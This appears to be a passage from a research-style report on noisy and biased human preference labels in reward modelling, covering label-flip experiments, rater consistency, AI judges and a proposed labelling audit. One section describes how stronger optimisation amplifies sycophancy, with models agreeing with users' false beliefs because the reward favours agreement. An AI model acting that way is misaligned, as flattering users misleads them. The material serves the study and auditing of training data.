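Random flips can also distort the weights if they are more common for some criteria than for others. *CleanRM* (2026) and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* both argue that noise rates vary by item. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the more accurate response when the tone is equal, and 90% prefer the better tone when accuracy is equal. If raters mislabel 5% of the accuracy pairs but 35% of the tone pairs, the fitted gaps are 1.82 and 0.49. The model would treat accuracy as nearly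 four times as important as tone, although raters care about them equally. More of these labels wouldn't correct this, but labels on pairs that trade accuracy against tone might.

Developers can't rely on raters to notice wrong labels. Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to compare chatbot responses and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they objected in only 18. Large errors can also remain in a published dataset for months. Wu recounts a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of comparisons. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

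### Why harder optimisation makes systematic error worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of training a language model on a reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

A larger β means harder optimisation. Halving every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can compensate for rewards that have all shrunk by the same factor by raising β, but doing so makes a systematic error worse.

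Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its responses, and raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time when the alternative is otherwise equally good. The reward model learns a bonus of 0.5 for agreement. If the responses are otherwise rewarded equally, the model will agree 29% of the time with a β of 1, 65% with a β of 4 and 97% with a β of 10. The method works because it amplifies mild preferences for useful traits in the same way.

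Independent errors in the scores of individual responses usually do less harm than a bonus for agreement. Suppose the true quality of responses and the errors in their rewards are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, its expected reward is 2.50 above average and its expected true quality is 1.25 above average, compared with 1.77 if the reward were perfect. Half of the apparent improvement is luck, but the real half keeps growing as the developer generates more responses. A bonus for agreement doesn't average out, because it raises the score of every response that agrees.

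Random errors are more dangerous if a few are very large. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, a few responses that agree with the user and have very high rewards can make a model agree more, even when such responses score lower on average. A large error in the reward for one rare response could have the same effect.

To test their theory, they took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a language model generate several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses increased, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that a biased reward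 changes behaviour in the predicted direction. The experiment did not trace the bias to the labels, so the claim that raters caused it is based on the mathematics and on earlier research into what raters prefer.

### Training on randomly reversed labels

In several 2026 experiments, researchers deliberately corrupted preference labels and measured the damage. Wu reversed random shares of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two sizes of reward model. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reversed random shares of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the labels without a separate reward model. Another AI model then compared the responses of models trained on the corrupted and original labels, so a 50% win rate for the model trained on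 corrupted labels means no damage.

| Labels reversed | Fall in reward model accuracy (Wu) | Win rate of the trained language model (Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 45.9% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 41.7% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 34.5% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | not tested |

Wu's accuracy figures fit the prediction that the order of responses mostly survives random label flips. Accuracy fell to chance only when half the labels were wrong. The language models' performance fell more, but the two experiments used different data and methods, so the columns don't show how much a given loss of accuracy lowers a language model's performance. Giving DPO the true flip rate helped only partly, raising the average win rate from 40.7% to 45.3%.

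Accuracy also understated the damage in Wu's experiment. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller reward model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy barely fell because nearly as many rankings became right as became wrong. Some rankings might have changed even if the model had been retrained on the original labels.

The average reward gap fell by half when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. If a model matched the label probabilities exactly, small gaps would halve at a flip rate of 25%, and large gaps at a lower rate. The smaller model's result is consistent with this, but the larger model's 33% is too high, so it can't have matched the probabilities exactly.

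Random label errors also made the reward models more dependent on response length. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half reversed, the labels contained no information, but the model still tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Noise in the labels can therefore cause systematic error in the reward, because when a model learns little from the labels, its scores depend more on whatever biases it already has.

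Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of this selection, as measured by the reward model trained on the original labels, fell from 0.335 points to about zero as the share of reversed labels rose to 50%. Every corrupted model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of responses to choose from increased. The test probably favors the original labels, because the model trained on them also measured the benefit, so any rater bias already in HH-RLHF would have counted as quality.

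Random errors seem to reduce a reward model's accuracy more when data are scarce. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 8,677 graded comparisons. When they replaced half the grades with random ones, which would reverse about a fifth of the preferences, average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Wu's models lost only 2.5 points with a fifth of preferences reversed, but they had more than 18 times as much data. The studies also used different benchmarks and models, so sample size may not fully explain the gap.

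Results from neighbouring fields disagree about whether a little noise is harmless. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that simulated four-legged robots trained on preference labels performed worse once nearly half of the labels were wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong annotations in tasks where a program checks the answer. Those annotations are answer keys rather than preferences, and a wrong key is wrong every time the model attempts the question, so the errors may be closer to systematic than random.

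### Training on errors with a pattern

Luo and colleagues compared random and systematic error in simulations where they knew the weights that determined each preference. They measured the angle between these true weights and the fitted ones, which is zero if the model has learned the right trade-offs. With no labels reversed, the angle was about 9 degrees. When they reversed between 10% and 40% of labels at random, it averaged 22 degrees. When the reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, it averaged 34 degrees.

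Correcting for the known flip rate made the size of the fitted weights more accurate in both cases but left the angles almost unchanged. This follows from the algebra, because a single flip rate can restore the scale of the rewards but contains no information about which criterion the errors were biased towards. Luo and colleagues' method, which gives less weight to labels that the model contradicts, reduced the 34-degree angle only to 32 degrees.

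Other experiments on patterned errors are harder to interpret. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, then separately on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. This would be a problem for developers, since raters are least consistent on close pairs. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the opposite. Reversing every label on a pair moves its reward gap from 0.20 to −0.20 if 55% of raters prefer the same response, and from 2.20 to −2.20 if 90% do. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute more to training. That is true of correct labels, but a reversed label on a clear pair affects training even more. The result needs replication before an auditor relies on it.

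Afsharrad and colleagues tested what they call systematic noise by moving grades one step up or down the scale. Even when they moved every grade, average accuracy was 84.6%, slightly higher than without noise. This doesn't show that reward models are robust to rater drift, which would move most grades in the same direction. They moved half of the grades up and half down, so the errors tended to cancel. The moves were also too small to reverse a preference, though they could turn "slightly better" into a tie.

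Human labels for a simulated robot hand may be a real case of systematic error. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found that the labels contradicted the task's built-in reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. Random slips alone can't make labels wrong more than half the time on average. Unless these figures exceed 50% only by chance, people were judging something other than what the built-in reward measures, and the paper's description of the labels as noisy would be misleading.

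None of these experiments changed the labelling standard partway through a dataset. The prediction that pooling two standards produces a reward that fits neither is therefore based on the algebra, and the simulations support it indirectly.

### Training only on pairs that raters agree about

An earlier study gives reason to doubt that keeping only the pairs on which raters agree would fix any harm done by noisy labels. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, asked 50 people to judge each of 200 pairs of movements by a simulated two-legged walker. They then trained walkers on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement. A score of 1 means the walker did as well as one trained on the task's built-in reward.

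| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly worse in all three tasks, but training on the highest-agreement pairs was no better than training on random pairs, and looked worse for standing and walking. People probably agree most about easy pairs, which contain little information about finer distinctions. The differences may understate the effects of selection, because 27 unusable pairs caused the two selected groups to overlap by about a quarter.

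The study is a limited guide to preference labels for chatbots. It measured how often raters agreed with each other rather than how often each rater gave the same answer twice. Each training label was also the majority view of 50 people, so most individual slips had already averaged out. Filtering might help more when each pair has only one label.

Agreement was also a poor sign of how useful later labels were. Fleiss's kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 during training, yet after the last round of feedback, the walkers trained on human labels scored 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53 on the three tasks, while those trained on labels computed from the built-in reward scored 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60. By then the movements were closer to the goal, and the majority view of 50 people helped less in improving them further.

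## Deciding whether preference labels are fit to train on

Developers rarely have to show that raters would repeat their labels before training a model on them. The case for requiring this has to rest on what developers would learn and what they would do differently. It can't rest on deleting labels that look unreliable, because the walker experiment suggests that selecting pairs by agreement can discard useful labels.

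### The argument for testing first

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need to know whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. Developers who use majority votes or personalised reward models assume that each rater has a preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types.

| Type of response | What happened | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
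| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the task or misused the scale | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Train on it and represent disagreement |

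When two raters disagree because they hold different values, a developer might reasonably fit a separate reward model for each. But if they disagree because neither has a view, the separate models would learn each rater's guesses.

Developers don't need every response to be valid. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that standard practice assumes this, and that their own assumption is weaker because it requires only that non-attitudes sometimes occur. But random guesses act like random flips of the labels, which shrink the gaps between rewards and leave their order intact. If everyone guesses on a pair, the labels will split evenly and the gap will be about zero, which fairly describes people with no preference.

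Guesses do more harm when raters base them on a cue such as length. If raters without a preference pick the longer response 70% of the time, and they guess on 30% of labels, the longer response will win 56% of otherwise even pairs. The reward model will then learn a bonus of 0.24 for length, which further training can amplify. An auditor can check for this bias by testing whether length predicts slight preferences better than strong ones.

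Some direct evidence suggests that irrelevant wording affects judgments. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. All the raters had passed attention checks, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The reactor prompts averaged 80 with one wording and 65 with the other, so some raters may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't.

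### Consistent annotators and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that consistent annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher than inconsistent ones, and that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, but if they are right, inconsistency would be making safety labels more permissive.

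Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead measured how much an annotator's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / variance expected in a random group of that annotator's ratings

They then split the annotators at the median ratio. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues chose the final set from 11 AI-written versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who scores a mild question about self-harm at 20 and a severe one at 90 will have a higher ratio than one who scores both at 90, though the first may be judging more carefully.

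People who rate near the top of the scale can also look consistent because they have little room to vary. Suppose two annotators see the same differences between prompts, but the strict one scores everything 30 points higher than the lenient one, up to the maximum of 100. If the lenient annotator scores the prompts in a severe theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the strict one scores them 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance is 250 for the lenient annotator and 80 for the strict one. Dividing by the variance of all the annotator's scores only partly corrects for this, because the ceiling lowers that variance too. With two such themes and a milder one that the lenient annotator scores from 10 to 50, the ratio averages 0.42 for the lenient annotator and 0.35 for the strict one, so the strict annotator still looks more consistent.

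The ceiling could therefore explain some of the −0.65 correlation that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and average harm rating. To estimate how much, researchers could simulate annotators who differ only in severity and calculate the same correlation.

The 18.6% is probably also too high. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and counted a score above 50 as harmful. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Similarly, the 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average rating by about 6.6 points.

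Some verdicts would have flipped even if Li and colleagues had removed half of the annotators at random. If 52 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, a random half of them will have the opposite majority about 28% of the time. Many prompts in PluriHarms could flip this way, because Li and colleagues deliberately drew 64% of the prompts from the middle of the harm range. Without a comparison against random halves, the 17 flips show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that inconsistency is the reason.

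### Objections to required testing

A basic retest is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Their most thorough version, with a larger retest, reworded questions and interviews, raises the cost by at least half. They suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one annotator's consistency, but at 80% agreement, 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A cheap retest can therefore assess a dataset as a whole, but not individual annotators.

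Checking individuals takes far more labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated that an expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of four preference datasets. Reasonable people disagree so often on these pairs that careful and careless annotators look much alike. Repeat labels often needed fewer checks, because they compare annotators with themselves. Under their model,

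repeat agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the share of pairs an annotator labels carefully, and δ is the chance that an annotator guesses even when being careful. If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is careful 95% of the time will repeat 93% of their labels, and one who is careful 80% of the time will repeat 86%. An auditor needs about 140 repeated pairs to tell the two apart, with a 5% risk of passing the less careful annotator and a 20% risk of failing the more careful one. An agreement of 86% could also come from a fully careful annotator whose pairs have responses closer in quality, with a δ of 0.28. Liu and colleagues propose basing bonuses on repeat agreement, but this would also reward annotators who always pick the longer response.

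Averaging over a large dataset reduces the effect of independent mistakes, but not of a preference for length that raters share. A richer noise model could correct label errors, and Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to such models, provided that they also represent systematic errors. Fitting these models requires information that single labels don't contain. Repeating a small set of labels would help supply it, so developers who plan to use a noise model still have reason to do limited testing.

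The most serious objection to testing labels is that nobody has shown it leads to better models. Models trained on human feedback work well in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the errors may be harmless in ordinary use, that training may be robust to them, or that the evaluations may contain the same errors as the training data. They accept that it's an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model. The experiments with reversed labels show that noise can do damage, but they don't show that retesting repairs it. A fair trial would train one model on all the labels, another on labels weighted by repeat agreement, and a third on a random subset carrying as much information as the weighted set. New raters would then compare the models' responses.

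Until someone runs that trial, there is little basis for requiring developers to discard labels that fail a test. The case for requiring them to measure and report repeat agreement is stronger, because nobody can measure it after a six-week labelling contract ends and the raters leave.

### Matching remedies to causes

The same level of disagreement can call for different remedies, and each remedy has its own risk.

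| What the auditor finds | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raters hold different lasting views of the same pairs | More raters per pair | The majority hides a minority's view |
| One person's answers vary, and the model should fit that person | Repeat labels from the same person | The person remembers and repeats a mistake |
| Raters interpret the criterion differently | Clearer instructions | The developer's judgment replaces the raters' |
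| Raters have drifted from an agreed standard | Retraining with anchor items | Raters learn the anchor items rather than the standard |
| Some raters are much less consistent on comparable pairs | Less weight for their labels | The combined standard shifts towards the other raters |
| Raters seldom repeat slight preferences | Less weight for them, or dropping them | The reward model learns little about close pairs |
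| Preferences have changed for a good reason | Dated labels, with recent ones favoured | Recent mistakes count most |
| Groups of raters consistently disagree | A separate model for each group | Each model has less data |

Clearer instructions would reduce annotators' discretion, which *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes as their freedom to decide which response is better when principles conflict or don't settle the choice. In the paper's example, a tired user asks for health advice, and the annotator must weigh accuracy, referral to a doctor and reassurance. Buyl and colleagues examined two safety datasets and concluded that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. An instruction to put accuracy before reassurance might make choices more repeatable. But the labels would no longer show how annotators themselves would balance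 the two, so the developer should disclose the rule. Rewording had only small effects in the survey experiments, which is a reason to try new instructions on a sample first.

Weighting annotators by consistency can also change the rating standard. In PluriHarms, favouring annotators with low inconsistency ratios would have made the harm ratings stricter, and a developer could mistake this change in values for a technical correction. Screening annotators in advance would not have prevented this, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

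Giving slight preferences less weight makes more sense than discarding them. Discarding them removes noisy labels, but it also removes the evidence that some responses are nearly equal, and a reward model trained only on strong preferences may then exaggerate small differences. In the small retest of chatbot users, people repeated 58.6% of slight preferences and 73.9% of strong ones. If a rater's two labels for the same comparison match with probability A, then 2A − 1 roughly measures how informative one label is about the rater's usual choice. This is 0.17 for slight preferences and 0.48 for strong ones, so a slight preference is about a third as informative.

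When people disagree consistently, demographic groups may be a poor way to divide them. Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits alone explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The 2.3% figure understates the role of traits in disagreement, since most of the variance came from differences between prompts. But safety models predicted ratings better when researchers fitted them to individuals, which was practical because each person had rated 150 prompts. A developer with 20 labels per person could not fit models to individuals nearly as well.

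### Preferences that change over time

Favouring recent labels makes sense only if the recent preference is the better guide. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six choices recurred twice in every session, with the positions and the order of the details shuffled. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

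Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and measured how much the model changed between sessions. When a person's answers and model were both unstable, a prediction model's error rate was 16 points higher than when both were stable. Much of that gap could come from noise in the test answers. If stable people have a flip rate of 5% and unstable people 20%, even a perfect model will do 15 points worse on the unstable group. But errors in the unstable group also tended to increase with the number of choices since training, which constant random error can't explain. Either people's preferences had changed, or they answered more carelessly later on.

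Some participants also relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why people changed, and recommend asking for reasons as well.

If the developer has decided to follow the latest preferences, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, offer a simple way to do it. Their version of direct preference optimisation multiplies each label's loss by a weight that depends on its age:

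weight = γ^age

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 gives old and new labels almost equal weight. In the earlier example, raters swapped their priorities between accuracy and tone, choosing the more accurate response 73% of the time at first and 27% later. With three weekly batches from each period and equal weights, the fitted gap is 0. If γ is 0.5 per week, the recent batches get most of the weight and the fitted gap is −0.75, close to the current value of −1.

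If nothing has changed, a γ of 0.5 leaves the six batches with about as much information as three. A γ of 0.8 would keep 88% of the information but adapt more slowly. Son and colleagues found that their method beat ordinary training when preferences drifted and matched it when they didn't. They simulated the drift, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the data, so they knew the newest labels were the right ones. If raters in a real project get tired in the last week and their labels get worse, the method will still give those labels the most weight.

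Developers can also keep collecting labels and retrain the reward model. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this helps the reward model keep up with the responses it scores, but it also makes the objective change during training and creates a feedback loop between the reward model and the model it trains. Repeating some anchor pairs in every round would help show whether the raters' standard had changed too.

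*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for asking the same people again later, because an immediate judgment can mislead when a response has delayed consequences. Someone might like a study plan on Monday and think less of it after failing an exam. The second judgment is based on better information, which is a good reason to prefer it.

### Why fixed cut-offs mislead

A reliability of 0.80, the target in several of the decision studies above, works poorly as a fixed requirement because the same raters can meet it on a varied set of responses and miss it on a set of similar ones, as the earlier example of restricted range showed. A developer could also raise the figure by adding easy pairs, which would make the data less useful. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest thresholds for different scales but also advise setting them by consequences, such as whether a change in rating would reverse a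 preference.

The repeat agreement that labels need depends on how they will be used. A set of labels with a 20% flip rate on every pair has a repeat agreement of 68%.

| Use of the labels | Effect of a 20% flip rate |
|---|---|
| Finding which of two AI models people prefer | A true win rate of 60% looks like 56%, which is still clearly above 50% with 1,000 labels |
| Training a reward model | The order of responses survives, but close pairs need about 2.8 times as many labels |
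| Testing a reward model | A perfect predictor of raters' usual choices scores only 80% |
| Deciding whether one particular response is acceptable | One label is wrong 20% of the time, and it takes a majority of 13 to bring this below 1% |

The last row assumes that each of the 13 raters is usually right and that their mistakes are independent. So 68% agreement could be adequate for comparing models but far too low for deciding whether to release a medical answer. For the medical answer, 95% agreement would be no better if the raters all rewarded confidence instead of accuracy.

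### Whether AI judges solve the problem

Near-perfect repeatability doesn't make an AI judge a good substitute for human raters. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses three times each. LLaMA gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average of nine human raters was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen.

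Random error can't explain the low correlations. The human raters agreed unusually closely, and their average had a reliability of 0.996, so correcting for noise would barely change the correlations. On average, LLaMA scored responses 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen nearly 10 points higher.

These judges are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the responses came from a very weak model, so the correlations are little evidence of how well a leading model would do. Still, any judge can be consistent and disagree with people. Rerunning a program on the same text also tests less than retesting a person, who has had time to forget, get tired or reconsider. Swapping the order of the responses or rewording the instructions tests more, as the earlier example of an AI judge with replayed and reversed pairs showed.

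An AI judge can also weigh values differently from people. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now superseded, differed significantly from human annotators in how they prioritised principles. They also found that training reward models on human preferences could bring them close to the human priorities.

Developers therefore still need human labels to check AI judges. Noise in those labels makes good judges look more alike, as it does with reward models. Repeat labels would help developers estimate how high a perfect judge could score.

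### What annotation studies report

Published papers seldom give readers enough detail to judge the labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers often reported how annotators were recruited, what expertise they had and how many items they labelled. They often left out how annotators were trained, how researchers settled disagreements and how closely annotators agreed, especially in studies that evaluated models. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven.

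An AI model extracted these details from the papers, and its output matched the researchers' final decisions about as well as two people matched each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606, compared with 0.585). Some entries will contain mistakes, but the broad pattern is probably sound.

A developer that publishes preference labels should report repeat agreement along with the time between ratings, how it chose the pairs, and its rule for ties. The dataset itself should include the date of each label, which is needed to apply Son and colleagues' weighting, and an anonymous code for each rater, so that users can distinguish changes in how individual raters judge from changes in who is rating.

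### A minimum audit for 50,000 labels

Suppose a developer plans to buy 50,000 binary labels from 100 raters over six weeks, with one label per pair and the left-right order randomised. The developer should include the audit in the contract and keep the raters for two weeks after the last batch, so that they can relabel pairs from every week. The margins of error below assume about 70% agreement and the modest differences between raters used in earlier examples.

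| Part of the audit | Extra judgments | Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats after two weeks | 1,000 | 10 random pairs per rater, half with the order reversed | 4 points on agreement |
| Repeats after one day | 500 | 5 random pairs per rater | 5 points on agreement |
| Anchor pairs | 1,500 | 50 trade-off pairs, with each rater judging the same 5 in weeks one, three and six | 6 points on a change between weeks |
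| Crossed raters | 800 | 10 teams of 2 raters, with both members judging the team's 20 pairs twice | About 0.09 on the item-by-rater component |

The audit adds 3,800 judgments, or 7.6%. At 50 cents each, they would cost $1,900 on top of the $25,000 for the original judgments. The results could justify the following decisions.

| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Agreement of about 75% at both intervals | Training on the labels and reporting a flip rate of 15% to 25% |
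| Agreement at least 7 points lower after two weeks than after one day | Checking the three rounds of anchor judgments for lasting changes of opinion |
| Agreement at least 7 points lower when the order is reversed | Checking that neither model's responses appeared mostly on one side |
| A shift of more than 6 points on the anchor pairs | Finding the cause before pooling the weeks, then relabelling or discounting some batches if necessary |
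| An item-by-rater component clearly larger than the residual | Paying for more raters per pair, or modelling groups separately |
| A residual clearly larger than the item-by-rater component | Testing clearer instructions, and collecting more labels if they don't help |
| Agreement close to 50% on one type of pair | Holding back those labels until a pilot shows whether raters are guessing or the question is unclear |

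None of these results would justify dismissing a rater. Someone who normally repeats 80% of their choices has a 12% chance of repeating six or fewer out of ten just by luck. If the developer suspects a rater, it should give that person at least 100 more repeated pairs, and give the same pairs to a few other raters for comparison.

If the result on every line is good, the developer can call the labels repeatable, but they could still be wrong. The developer should also ask subject experts to check 200 randomly chosen labels from pairs in which only one response is factually correct. If raters chose the wrong response in 15% of these pairs, the margin of error on that figure would be about 5 percentage points. If the wrong responses they chose are mostly the longer or more confident ones, buying more labels from the same raters would not help.
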